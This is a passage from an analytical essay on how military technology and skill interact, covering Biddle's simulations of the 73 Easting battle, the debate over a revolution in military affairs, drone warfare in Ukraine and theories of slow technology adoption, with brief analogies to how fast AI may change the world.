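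This also helps explain the Marines' success with old equipment. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty, and destroying an empty vehicle doesn't require the latest tank.

### Fighting the battle again on a computer

To find out how much each factor mattered, Biddle used Janus, a US Army simulation that represents individual vehicles and weapons. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, had already recreated the battle in Janus, using battlefield surveys and participant interviews that researchers conducted soon after the war. Biddle modified this recreation by correcting Iraqi mistakes, removing American technology or making the American advance clumsier, then compared the losses.

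| Version of the battle | US technology | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Both mistakes corrected | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Only positions corrected | Thermal sights, air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Only warning corrected | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
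| No thermal sights, warning given | Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights, both mistakes | Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out US advance | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles in the battle, so they would have lost more than 70 percent of their force against a defence that made neither mistake. Iraqi losses in that version fell from 86 to about 30.

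The last row shows that the attackers needed skill too. In the real battle, the Americans arrived together and in good order after a long drive through the storm. In this version, they arrive in small groups, as a poorly trained unit might. Each group still destroys some Iraqi tanks from long range, but too few, and the surviving tanks fire back when the Americans come into view.

### Why the effects cannot simply be added up

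No single figure describes what thermal sights contribute, because the number of American vehicles they save depends on how the Iraqis fight. When the Iraqis make both mistakes, taking the sights away raises American losses from 2 vehicles to 16, an increase of 14. When the Iraqis have warning but keep their poor positions, taking the sights away raises losses from about 2 to 39, an increase of about 37, over twice the increase in the first case.

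The effects of correcting the Iraqi mistakes aren't additive either. In the simulations, the Americans lost 3 more vehicles when the Iraqis only had better positions, and almost no more when they only had a warning. Adding those effects together would predict 5 American losses if the Iraqis had both, but the simulated figure was almost 50.

The reason is that the Americans needed only one Iraqi mistake. If the Iraqi tanks were exposed, the Americans could destroy them from farther away than the Iraqis could see, whether or not the crews were inside. If the tanks were well dug in but the crews were away, the Americans could destroy them at close range before the crews were ready. The Americans faced a real fight only when the Iraqis corrected both mistakes. Without thermal sights, the Americans relied much more on catching the crews unprepared, which is why the warning then made such a difference.

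This pattern arises partly because losses can't fall below zero, so an attacker who is already losing only 2 vehicles has almost nothing to gain from a further advantage. But the pattern still makes it hard to judge a weapon or a reform by changing one thing at a time. An Iraqi general who had tested better positions alone, or better warning alone, would have concluded that neither was worth the trouble.

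Christenson and Zirkle had found something similar when they turned the Iraqi vehicles to face the American attack. This made almost no difference when only the Americans had thermal sights, but it made an enormous difference when the Iraqis had them too.

### Where the sudden change appears

When the Iraqis make both mistakes, the Americans lose 40 vehicles without air supremacy or thermal sights, 16 with air supremacy alone and 2 with both. The Iraqis fight the same way in all three versions, so technology alone could cut the attackers' losses to a twentieth in this battle. But when the Iraqis avoid both mistakes, the Americans lose almost 50 vehicles even with both technologies.

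Biddle describes technology as a wedge between skilled and unskilled armies, an early version of the prediction he later made in *Military Power*. His figures support this, because defensive skill made a much larger difference against the more advanced attacker. When the attackers have both American technologies, they lose almost 48 more vehicles if the defenders correct the two mistakes. When the attackers have neither technology, even the careless defence destroys 40 of their 68 vehicles, so a careful one could have destroyed at most 28 more.

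The simulations give less support to the other half of that prediction, that new weapons change little between equally skilled armies, because none of them tests a careful defence against attackers without American technology. The careful defence destroyed almost 50 of the 68 attacking vehicles despite that technology, so the technology could have saved at most about 20, compared with 38 against the careless defence. It must have mattered less against the careful defence, but 20 vehicles out of 68 would not be a small effect, and the true figure could be anywhere below that. Biddle offers the idea as a hypothesis.

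He therefore warned the United States against cutting training to pay for new weapons. The weapons would help it most against unskilled enemies, whom it could already beat with few losses, and an American army that let its skills decline could one day be in Iraq's position.

Skill protects only the armies that have it from the effects of new technology. The sudden change appears when an army that can use the new weapons fights an opponent that hasn't learned to survive them. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) compares the Gulf War's result to the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British force lost 48 dead and killed or wounded more than 25,000 Sudanese.

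Biddle's article is not about AI, but the same distinction matters for the damping argument. Average use of a technology across an economy can rise smoothly while the gap between one capable user and an unprepared rival opens very quickly. Slow growth in average use would therefore be weak evidence that the rival is safe.

### How far to trust the simulations

The exact numbers are uncertain. Christenson and Zirkle could run each version only three times, and averaged the results. Janus involves chance, so with only three runs a difference between 2 and 5 losses might be random, but a difference between 2 and 50 is much less likely to be. They had to represent the sandstorm by cutting off ordinary vision at 400 metres. Their data on the tank guns were also crude, and the simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones had fired 125. Even so, the simulated vehicle losses on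 both sides were close to those in the real battle.

The figure of almost 50 also depends on how well the Iraqis dig in their tanks. Biddle let the tanks hide completely until a target came into view. Army analysts ran their own version in which they hid only the hulls and left the turrets showing. This partial concealment again gained the defenders little, and the results were much closer to those of Biddle's versions with one mistake corrected.

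The real Iraqi army would have needed more than better-dug positions. Janus gives every crew American standards of performance unless the user specifies otherwise, so correcting the two mistakes in the simulation produces something close to an American unit in Iraqi tanks, without the poor gunnery and maintenance of the real Iraqis. The simulation is better evidence of what a very good defence could have done than of what Iraq could have achieved with a few reforms.

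The Americans also follow the same routes in every version. McMaster told Biddle that he would have used the same plan in any of them, but a commander whose first dozen vehicles were burning might well have stopped and called for help. Some of the highest loss figures may therefore be too high.

### The critics and Biddle's reply

In 1997 the journal International Security published three critiques of the article. Biddle answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

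Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts complained that Biddle had built a theory of war on a computer model of one short battle, 73 Easting, and Thomas Keaney thought the battle was unrepresentative. Biddle replied that the simulations took up about eight of the article's 40 pages, and that 73 Easting involved only about 100 of the 1,200 or more armoured vehicles in the Iraqi blocking force. The other battles against that force had gone much the same way. This is a good answer to the charge that 73 Easting was unrepresentative, but it is weaker evidence that skill and technology interacted, because the other battles also pitted skilled, well-equipped Americans against unskilled Iraqis. Outside the simulations, the evidence for the interaction comes mostly from comparisons with the training centre and with earlier wars.

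The same three critics gave air power more credit, arguing that the Iraqis fought so badly because of the bombing. Biddle pointed out that they had fought about as badly in their long war with Iran, when they faced no serious threat from the air. The bombing had not paralysed them either, since they moved the blocking force into position after the ground war began.

Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough to produce the result without the other. To show that skill was enough, he cited the battle at the Burqan oil field, where lightly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that defenders have often done this, and that the Coalition mostly attacked prepared positions, which normally brings far heavier losses than defending.

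As evidence for the role of technology, Press cited the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the M1A1's armour had made it nearly invulnerable even at close range. Biddle replied that at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored only 4 to 11 hits there, which reflects their poor gunnery more than the strength of American armour. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner, and a skilled defender would have set up many more such shots.

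Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory, and counted 1967 as another, while Biddle wanted to explain why losses in 1991 were less than a tenth of those in 1967. Press could be right that the Coalition would have won easily with only one of its advantages, even if Biddle is right that it needed both to win with so few dead.

The military historian Trevor Dupuy put even more weight on skill. In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), he wrote that without the air campaign the ground war would have taken longer and more Americans would have died, but it would have been "hardly less one-sided". He quoted Rafael Eytan, an Israeli chief of staff, who said after defeating Syrian forces in 1982 that the result would have been the same if the two armies had swapped weapons.

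Biddle came close to this view in his reply to Press. He suspected that Iraq would have done about as badly in 1991 with American equipment if its troops had used it no better than they used their own. Christenson and Zirkle had got a very different result in simulations that gave both sides thermal sights. The Iraqis, still in their original positions, destroyed nearly two American vehicles for each one they lost. But every simulated Iraqi tank had a crew on board that fought to American standards. Neither set of simulations put American equipment in the hands of soldiers as poorly trained as the real Iraqis, so Biddle's suspicion remains untested.

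## The revolution in military affairs and the case against it

Many people who watched the Gulf War thought they were seeing a revolution in military affairs (RMA), and they already had a theory to explain it, which was originally Soviet. In the 1970s and 1980s, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, and other Soviet officers wrote about a coming "military-technical revolution". They expected armies to connect sensors to accurate long-range weapons in networks called reconnaissance-strike complexes. Such a network could find a tank column far behind the front and hit it before it moved. The Soviet Union never managed to build these networks, although its theorists, according to Zagorodnyuk (2026) in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, thought the first armies to do so could gain more than a tenfold advantage.

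Andrew Marshall took up the idea in Washington, where he ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studied long-term military competition. His office broadened the Soviet concept to include the new methods and organisations an army would need, and called the result a revolution in military affairs. The Gulf War then seemed to confirm the idea, and by 1996 Admiral William Owens was describing a "system of systems" that could find, track and destroy targets across a whole theatre of war.

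Under Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, the Pentagon pursued these ideas as "transformation". Western armed forces became smaller, stocked less ammunition, and relied on a few expensive systems that worked best when friendly aircraft controlled the sky. The ideas appealed partly because they promised to save money. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls that American governments were cutting forces after the Cold War and liked the prospect of getting more from less. In 2009 a later defence secretary cancelled the US Army's most ambitious project, a family of networked vehicles, sensors and robots named Future Combat Systems.

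### Two versions of the thesis

The strongest form of the RMA thesis is that weapons, doctrine and organisation must change together, and that armies that buy new weapons but fight as before gain little from them. Zagorodnyuk adds that in a real revolution, established ways of fighting stop working, and an army that clings to them can no longer compete. He doesn't count railways and the telegraph as a revolution by this standard, because they transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left battlefield doctrine largely as it was.

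In the popular version of the revolution in military affairs (RMA), weapons alone decide who wins. Wirtz calls this belief in a silver bullet and compares it to Hilaire Belloc's verse about colonial soldiers who had the Maxim machine gun when their enemies did not. Few serious writers defend this version. In *Roundtable XII-9* (2021), by Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin complains that critics of the RMA sometimes attack a paper tiger. But a government that rejects the popular version in its doctrine can still budget as if it were true, by cutting training to pay for equipment.

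The strong version of the RMA thesis is closer to Biddle's theory than the long dispute between them suggests. Both sides think a weapon's effect depends on how an army uses it, but they disagree about whether new technology makes the old methods obsolete. Biddle thinks the modern system still works if armies apply it more rigorously as weapons improve, while RMA theorists think that at some point more rigour isn't enough and armies have to fight differently.

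### Can anyone recognise a revolution in time?

Historians tend to agree on a military revolution only after the wars that demonstrated it. Zagorodnyuk thinks one is under way now, but he concedes that people rarely recognise these changes as they happen. The theory is supposed to guide planning, but if analysts apply the label once they know who won, it can't explain the victory or help a defence ministry choose which of today's weapons to buy.

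T.X. Hammes of the US National Defense University, debating Biddle in Foreign Affairs' *Out of the Trenches* (2023), replies that a revolution can be real even if the people living through it miss it. He gives the example of 1918, when an observer of the year's offensives would have seen massed infantry and artillery and little that looked new. The German storm troops and the British tanks at Amiens pointed to the armoured campaigns of 1939 and 1940, but this was clear only in hindsight.

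Biddle replied that advocates of transformation had been announcing a revolution for more than thirty years, while battle results still differed from earlier ones only in degree. Hammes's own example took about twenty years. I don't think that refutes Hammes, but a prediction with no deadline is hard to test and of little use to anyone deciding what to buy this year.

### The same weapons, different results

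Biddle (2023), in *Back in the Trenches*, his Foreign Affairs essay on Ukraine, points out that armies fighting with the same technology have had very different results, which we wouldn't expect if technology determined how wars go. In 1914 the Germans advanced more than 200 miles in four weeks against machine guns and modern artillery. The front then barely moved for three years, until attackers broke through repeatedly in 1918. Tanks made famous breakthroughs in the Second World War, but at Kursk the Germans suffered more than 160,000 casualties and lost over 700 armoured vehicles without breaking the Soviet defence.

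He finds the same variety in Ukraine. Russia overran 42,000 square miles in the first month of its invasion, but later took ten months to capture the city of Bakhmut and suffered perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 casualties there. In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured 2,300 square miles around Kharkiv from an army that had drones and precision weapons.

This is strong evidence against the popular version but weaker evidence against the strong version, whose defenders also expect results to vary, because some armies reorganise around a new technology and others don't. Refuting the strong version would require evidence that armies using the old methods still succeed against opponents who have mastered the new ones. Kharkiv is the closest example, but the Russian defences there were shallow and poorly prepared, and Russia had hardly reorganised around drones by then.

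### Opponents adapt

The strategist Colin Gray warned in 1996 that the advantages of the RMA would not last. He wrote that in war, as in sport, "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday." He expected the technology to spread especially fast because much of it came from commercial firms. He also thought an army that depended on information would suffer more when an enemy interrupted its flow.

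In June 2022, for example, the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher that fires GPS-guided rockets. The Russians learned to jam the GPS signal, and the rockets became much less accurate.

Biddle thinks changes in behaviour matter more than such technology. A company of 100 soldiers bunched together in the open on a 200-yard front could be wiped out by a single volley from an artillery battalion. If the same company spreads out over a front of 1,000 yards and a depth of 200, it might lose fewer than ten soldiers. With some concealment and a badly centred volley, it might lose perhaps five. Armies have been spreading out for two centuries. By 1991, a force the size of Napoleon's at Waterloo covered about 3,000 times as much ground as his had.

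Adaptation can also limit what an army is able to do, which casualty figures don't measure. Biddle acknowledges that an army that only hides and spreads out can't accomplish much else. If soldiers avoid being killed by drones only by giving up large attacks, drones have changed the war even though the loss rate has stayed the same.

The damping argument about AI has the same weakness. A bank might keep its fraud losses steady despite AI-generated forgeries by making customers come to a branch. Anyone who looked only at the losses would conclude that AI had changed very little.

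### Information systems create their own problems

The RMA was supposed to give commanders a clear view of the battlefield. Jon Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) argues that soldiers now struggle with their own information systems as much as with the enemy. His cases include British radar in 1940, American drones after 2001, and a special operations task force in Iraq with which he served as an officer.

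In his theory, how well an information system works depends on how predictable the military problem is and whether the organisation follows fixed procedures or lets its people improvise.

| | Fixed procedures | Improvised procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable problem | Managed practice: the system works well | Problematic practice: tinkering does harm as often as good |
| Unpredictable problem | Insulated practice: routines lose touch with the battlefield | Adaptive practice: users repair what no longer works |

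Lindsay expects armies to move through all four conditions. When a system works well, the enemy has a reason to behave unpredictably. The army's routines then stop matching reality, and after some bad experiences its people begin to improvise. The enemy eventually settles on the tactics that work best and becomes predictable again, but by then the army's people are each modifying the system in their own way. Headquarters imposes standard procedures, and the cycle starts again.

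Biddle reviewed the book for the roundtable and found the argument persuasive, but he and the security scholar Myriam Dunn Cavelty were unsure why Lindsay had chosen these cases. Biddle also thought the cases did not always show how the handling of information affected military power. Lindsay presents the theory as a conjecture. He has since applied it to military AI in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*.

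Defenders of the RMA can point to Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture. Zagorodnyuk credits it with cutting the time between finding a target and firing at it to minutes, and sometimes seconds. Ukrainian brigades also modify their own drones and share successful changes through messaging apps. This is a good example of what Lindsay calls adaptive practice. His theory would also predict problems later, when hundreds of local solutions have to work together.

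### Biddle's figures from Ukraine

In his 2023 essay, Biddle tested the claim of a revolution by comparing losses in Ukraine with losses in the world wars. He reasoned that if drones and precision weapons had made the tank obsolete, the armies in Ukraine should be losing tanks at higher rates than earlier armies had.

| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those at the start |
|---|---|
| Russia, first 350 days in Ukraine | 50 to 96 percent |
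| Ukraine, first 350 days | At least 51 percent |
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98 percent |
| Germany, 1943 | 113 percent |
| Germany, 1944 | 122 percent |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109 percent |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80 percent |

Loss rates can exceed 100 percent because factories kept replacing the losses. The Russian range is wide because Biddle used two counts. Oryx, a group that verifies losses from photographs, had confirmed the loss of 1,688 Russian tanks out of about 3,400, while Ukraine claimed 3,253. He found the same pattern in the air. Ukraine had lost more than a third of its prewar aircraft in almost a year and a half, while Germany's losses in 1943 were two and a half times the size of its January fleet.

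Biddle wrote in a Military Times op-ed that some of the weapons are new, but "the results they produce are mostly not."

Hammes objected that 80 percent of the British losses at Amiens were mechanical breakdowns. If so, the Germans knocked out only about 20 percent of the British tanks, and the most dramatic figure in the table mainly reflects how unreliable early tanks were. Biddle, who was short of space, did not address this in his reply. The German and Soviet figures from the Second World War are still higher than most of the Russian range. But Hammes pointed out that those armies fought huge mobile battles. Tanks in Ukraine mostly supported small infantry attacks, and both sides still lost more than half of them.

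### Does the artillery figure count deaths or casualties?

Biddle also compared how many casualties artillery caused for every hundred rounds. His figures were about two in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine. For Ukraine he started with the government's estimate of 146,820 Russian losses in the first year, assumed that artillery had caused 85 percent of them, and divided by the 1.65 million rounds that the Brookings Institution thought Ukraine had fired:

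146,820 × 0.85 ÷ 1,650,000 = 0.076, or 7.6 per hundred rounds

The figures for the world wars include both killed and wounded, so the comparison would fail if the 146,820 were all deaths. With three wounded for every death, for example, the Ukrainian figure would be about 30 casualties per hundred rounds, ten times the rate of the Second World War.

Ukrainian announcements at the time were ambiguous about whether the total counted only deaths. The Kyiv Independent's *General Staff* report of 24 February 2023 described the 146,820 as troops "lost". Three days earlier, Interfax-Ukraine's *AFU destroy about 760 invaders, ten tanks, four artillery systems, five UAVs* (2023) quoted the General Staff's running total as people "liquidated", which sounds like deaths.

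Other evidence strongly suggests that the Ukrainian count covers all casualties, not only deaths. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Inglorious losses* (2022) reported a Ukrainian claim that more than 92,000 Russians had been killed. A month earlier, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, had estimated over 100,000 killed and injured combined. Unless Milley's figure was far too low, 92,000 deaths would mean that hardly any Russians had been wounded. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, told Newsweek in *Russia Loses 850 Troops and 16 APVs in a Day* (2024) that the Ukrainian count was plausible if it included casualties of every kind. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *1,500,000 — the cost of aggression that russia is trying to hide* (2026) now describes the same running total as "killed and wounded", and DW has reported an outside estimate of Russian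 casualties close to that total.

Biddle's op-ed calls the figure casualties, which is almost certainly right, so he was comparing casualties with casualties. But a government at war produced the number and may have exaggerated it. If the true figure is lower, Ukraine would be closer to the world wars, which would help his case.

It is harder to say whether eight fits the trend. Hammes called the rise from three to eight a 266 percent increase (it is 167 percent) and credited drones, which let gunners see where their shells land. Biddle saw a steady gain of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year, mostly from bigger shells and better fuses.

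AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity is very sensitive to rounding here. In Biddle's figures, the rate rose from two to three in the 26 years between the middle of the First World War and the middle of the Second. At that pace, the rise from three to eight would have taken 130 years. It took 80, which makes a discontinuity of 50 years. But Biddle's figures are round numbers. If the true values for the two world wars were 1.6 and 3.4, the rise to eight would have taken only 66 years at the old pace, and Ukraine would be slightly behind the trend. Three data points are also too few to show whether the increase since 1945 came gradually or all at once.

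### What changed after 2023

Drones have since replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the Russian military, asked commanders or intelligence officers from more than 15 Ukrainian battalions and brigades what share of current casualties drones caused. He said in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* that the most common answer was 80 percent, and that answers ranged from 75 to 95 percent. One brigade commander thought artillery had caused 90 percent of casualties in the summer of 2023. The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a British commentary on defence procurement, calls this shift "a rupture".

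Biddle's calculation no longer describes the war because it assumed that artillery caused 85 percent of casualties. Zagorodnyuk reports that drone units now cause over 80 percent of Russian casualties and that Ukraine made and deployed about 4 million drones in 2025. Euromaidan Press, using Ukrainian figures, puts Russian casualties that year at 418,000. Eighty percent of that is about 334,000, so the equivalent calculation for drones gives roughly eight casualties per hundred drones.

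That happens to match Biddle's figure for shells. The drone figure is only a crude average, because some drones scout or attack vehicles, some fly many missions, and many never reach a target. But the match suggests that a drone is not dramatically deadlier than an artillery round. The change was that Ukraine could make millions of drones cheaply.

Biddle's comparison can't capture how tank losses have changed. By Ukraine's count, Russia lost about nine tanks a day in the first year of the war. The totals the Kyiv Independent reported in April and at the end of August 2026 imply just over three a day. Over the same period, Russian personnel losses rose from about 400 a day to almost 1,300.

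By Biddle's measure, tanks look safer now than they did in 2022. Lee's explanation is that armoured assaults have become uncommon, mainly because of drones. One Ukrainian unit with night bombers has pushed Russian commanders to keep their tanks further behind the front after dark. Tanks kept in the rear are less likely to be destroyed, but they are also less useful. Biddle's 2023 figures describe the first year of the war reasonably well, but they should not be used to describe 2025 or 2026.

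### The case for a new revolution

Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, thinks these changes amount to a new RMA. Precision used to be expensive, so Western armies bought small numbers of precise weapons. Cheap electronics now let armies use them in huge numbers, which he calls "affordable precise mass". Russia has recently sent almost a thousand long-range drones into Ukraine in a single night.

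His most important argument is about control of the air, which Western armies plan to win before moving on the ground beneath it. In Ukraine, an air force could drive enemy aircraft away and still leave thousands of small drones flying at treetop height. Anyone who gathers troops for a large attack loses many of them before they reach the enemy, so Russia now sends a few soldiers forward at a time. If control of the air no longer makes it safe to move, a central part of Western doctrine has stopped working, which meets his test for a revolution.

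Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains mathematically why massing troops has become dangerous. In the Lanchester equations, which describe continuous gunfire, doubling a force makes it four times as powerful, so commanders should concentrate their troops. The naval officer Wayne Hughes developed different equations for missiles, which arrive in salvos. If a column of ten vehicles can shoot down 20 drones, a salvo of 20 achieves nothing, but a salvo of 30 could destroy the entire column. Davis thinks drones behave like Hughes's missiles, so troops must cross the area that drones can reach in small groups, come together briefly to take an objective, and scatter again.

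The low cost of drones also weakens one of Biddle's replies to Hammes. Biddle cited a RUSI estimate that only one drone mission in three succeeded, and other estimates as low as one in ten. Davis answers that an army can buy more than 130 small attack drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile, so even if only one in ten succeeds, it gets 13 hits.

The Moscow defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov also expects a revolution in military affairs, according to *How Russia Sees the Drone War in Ukraine* (Revishvili, 2026).

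### The case for evolution

Lee himself warns against generalising from the 80 percent figure. Drones cause so many casualties partly because Russian soldiers now advance in ones and twos, and firing shells at a single man is wasteful. When North Korean troops attacked in larger groups in Kursk, Ukrainian artillery, once able to fire freely, inflicted heavy losses on them. Lee expects artillery to be the main killer again in a large conventional war, at least at the beginning.

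Drones also get more expensive as they improve. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said in the same conversation that a drone with long range, a large payload, and resistance to jamming and bad weather is a cruise missile. Defences are improving too. One Ukrainian brigade told Lee that it had used more than 60 drones against two heavily protected Russian tanks, and that the first stopped only because its gearbox exploded. At $500 each, though, those drones cost about $30,000, far less than a tank.

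A commentary from the Hoover Institution argues that drones have proved less useful for taking and holding ground than for hitting exposed targets, and that armies still need armour. It compares Ukraine's drone-hunting drones to the first fighter planes, which appeared after reconnaissance aircraft had shown their value. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, accepts that a tactical revolution has occurred but doubts that aerial drones will dominate for long as countermeasures develop. Wirtz regards drones as the next phase of the information revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s, and expects something else to eventually overshadow them.

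Biddle's theory also still explains much of the fighting in Ukraine. The Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs* describes a later essay in which he attributed the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive to a familiar deep Russian defence. Russia's small assault groups are an extreme form of the dispersion and concealment that armies learned by 1918. They have had some success. Euromaidan Press cites estimates that Russia occupied 31 to 34 percent more territory in 2025 than in 2024.

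### What would settle the argument

The two camps largely agree on what is happening on the battlefield, so more statistics on drone casualties are unlikely to settle their dispute. Believers in a revolution can emphasise the abrupt change in use, since drones' share of casualties rose from a small minority to a large majority in about two years. Biddle can emphasise the outcome, because the movement of the front has changed much less.

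Biddle's theory and the strong RMA thesis predict different outcomes if a skilled army attacks a badly organised defence that has plenty of drones. Biddle's theory implies that the attackers should still be able to break through, as skilled attackers did against shallow defences in 1918 and 2022. If the strong RMA thesis is right, an attack by the old methods should fail, and only an army reorganised around drones should succeed.

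Lee considers Ukraine's surprise attack into the Kursk region in August 2024 the last real breakthrough of the war. The defenders were poorly trained conscripts whose fortifications did not form a coherent system, and Biddle would expect such a defence to fail. But Russia also had few capable drone units in the area, so it is unclear whether poor organisation or a lack of drones let the Ukrainians through.

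Ukraine attacked again near Kursk and Belgorod in the spring of 2025, without surprise, and failed. Lee thinks a successful attack now depends on finding and suppressing the enemy's drone teams. If an army learns to do that and then advances with infantry, armour and artillery, Biddle could reasonably argue that the modern system has absorbed the drone as it absorbed the tank. So far neither side has done this for long enough to take more than a village. Most Ukrainian brigades have had little recent practice in attacking because they have spent two years on the defensive.

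## Why new technology takes time to change outcomes

Delays between a new technology's arrival and its effects have several causes, and some of them make the effects larger instead of more gradual. Drones went from causing a small minority of casualties in Ukraine to causing most of them in about two years, while electricity took more than half a century to spread through the world's leading armed forces. People who expect AI to change the world gradually usually think it will be more like electricity, and they attribute the delay to the time adoption takes.

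### Four causes of delay

Suppose an army buys radios that let its platoons talk directly to each other. At first it gains little, because its procedures still send each message through headquarters and senior officers dislike being bypassed. This organisational friction lasts until the army changes its training, procedures and incentives.

The army may also lack things the radios depend on, such as batteries, technicians and factories that make spare parts. Economists call these complements. Even a general eager to reorganise may have to wait years for enough trained technicians.

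Once the radios work, the enemy may learn to jam them or listen in. Opponent adaptation like this doesn't delay use, but the army would gain less than it had hoped even if every platoon had a radio and knew how to use it.

The enemy may also buy the same radios. If that takes twenty years, the first army keeps its advantage for twenty years. Slow spread to rivals therefore counts against the damping argument, because it gives the new technology more time to upset the balance between the two sides.

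Biddle's theory is mainly about how opponents adapt and the skill that lets them do so. His model takes each side's weapons as given and doesn't cover how long either army needed to acquire them. At 73 Easting the Americans already had thermal sights and knew how to use them, but how much the sights helped still depended on how the Iraqis had prepared. The theory could therefore hold even if armies adopted every new weapon within a month.

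In Biddle's account, friction mainly slows the defence against new weapons. The claim that organisations are slow to adopt useful technology needs other evidence.

### Aircraft carriers and the cost of adopting

In 2010 the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain which states take up a military innovation and how fast it spreads. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he thinks that once states know about the innovation, both depend mostly on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

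*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but was so committed to battleships that it valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot the battleships' targets. The United States and Japan, rising naval powers with less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could strike on its own.

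A navy that understands this still needs a crew that can launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet, which is extremely hard to do well. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

Most countries never tried to adopt carrier warfare. They preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten other countries' carriers. Because carrier warfare was hard to adopt, they turned to countering it. Friction can therefore lead to opponent adaptation, though the two are different.

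Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are very expensive but require little organisational change, so a state that can pay for them doesn't have to remake its armed forces before they matter.

In other cases armies could afford and obtain new technology but still had to learn how to use it. Every country in mid-nineteenth-century Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly. Other armies then reorganised to do the same.

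Horowitz also expects technologies with commercial uses to spread to rivals faster than purely military ones such as stealth. Businesses built dense railway networks to ship goods, which made it hard for any one army to keep an advantage in railways. A weapon's effect can also reverse as it spreads. Machine guns helped attackers when only one side had them, but when both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, the guns contributed to the stalemate of the First World War.

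Like Biddle's theory, this one can become circular if analysts call an organisation adaptable only because it adapted. When Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups taking up suicide bombing, he measured a group's flexibility by its age. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that this measure did not fit the management research behind the theory and proposed using the group's size instead.

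Horowitz expects friction to vary widely between uses of AI. Software that analyses drone footage, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven, threatens nobody's status and is fairly easy to introduce. Replacing a few expensive piloted aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be much harder for an air force run by fighter pilots. A single estimate of how long "AI adoption" takes therefore seems doubtful, even within one organisation.

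### How armies and navies electrified

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, studied electricity, a much broader technology than the carrier. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, has many uses, and makes other technologies more useful. They argue that such technologies have their largest military effects late, because armed forces need new skills, further inventions and different ways of organising before they can use them well. They traced two uses of electricity, comparing a service that adopted each use early with one that adopted it late.

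| Use of electricity | First equipment | First use in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, Britain | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, Britain, with patchy coverage |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938, Germany |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, Britain | First World War | 1914, half the British battle fleet |
| Electric firing of army guns | 1950s, United States | 1960s, Vietnam | 1960s, United States |

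Navies began to use radio widely about 26 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and air forces did so after about 50 years.

Organisational friction caused some of this delay. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had made their own decisions at sea, and senior officers saw that radio would let people on land give them orders.

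There were also too few electricians. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer, proposed a corps of naval and military electricians in 1890. The United States had no such corps until the war with Spain in 1898, when a General Electric executive organised a thousand volunteers. Fiske complained that most people who became good at electrical work in the navy left for civilian jobs.

People also guessed wrong about what electricity would be good for. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Fiske, one of the most far-sighted officers of his day, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

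The Russian army sponsored research, trained scientists, tested equipment and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts, including high-voltage transformers, until the First World War cut off the supply. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also didn't know how to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could learn their marching orders. Russia had been falling behind in electricity for decades, but much of the damage came in this one battle, when the Germans captured 100,000 men.

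Ding and Dafoe compare this record with the submarine, which had few uses beyond carrying weapons and needed only a small group of specialists. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Russia kept up much better with submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric ones before the war, and its best classes were as good as any abroad.

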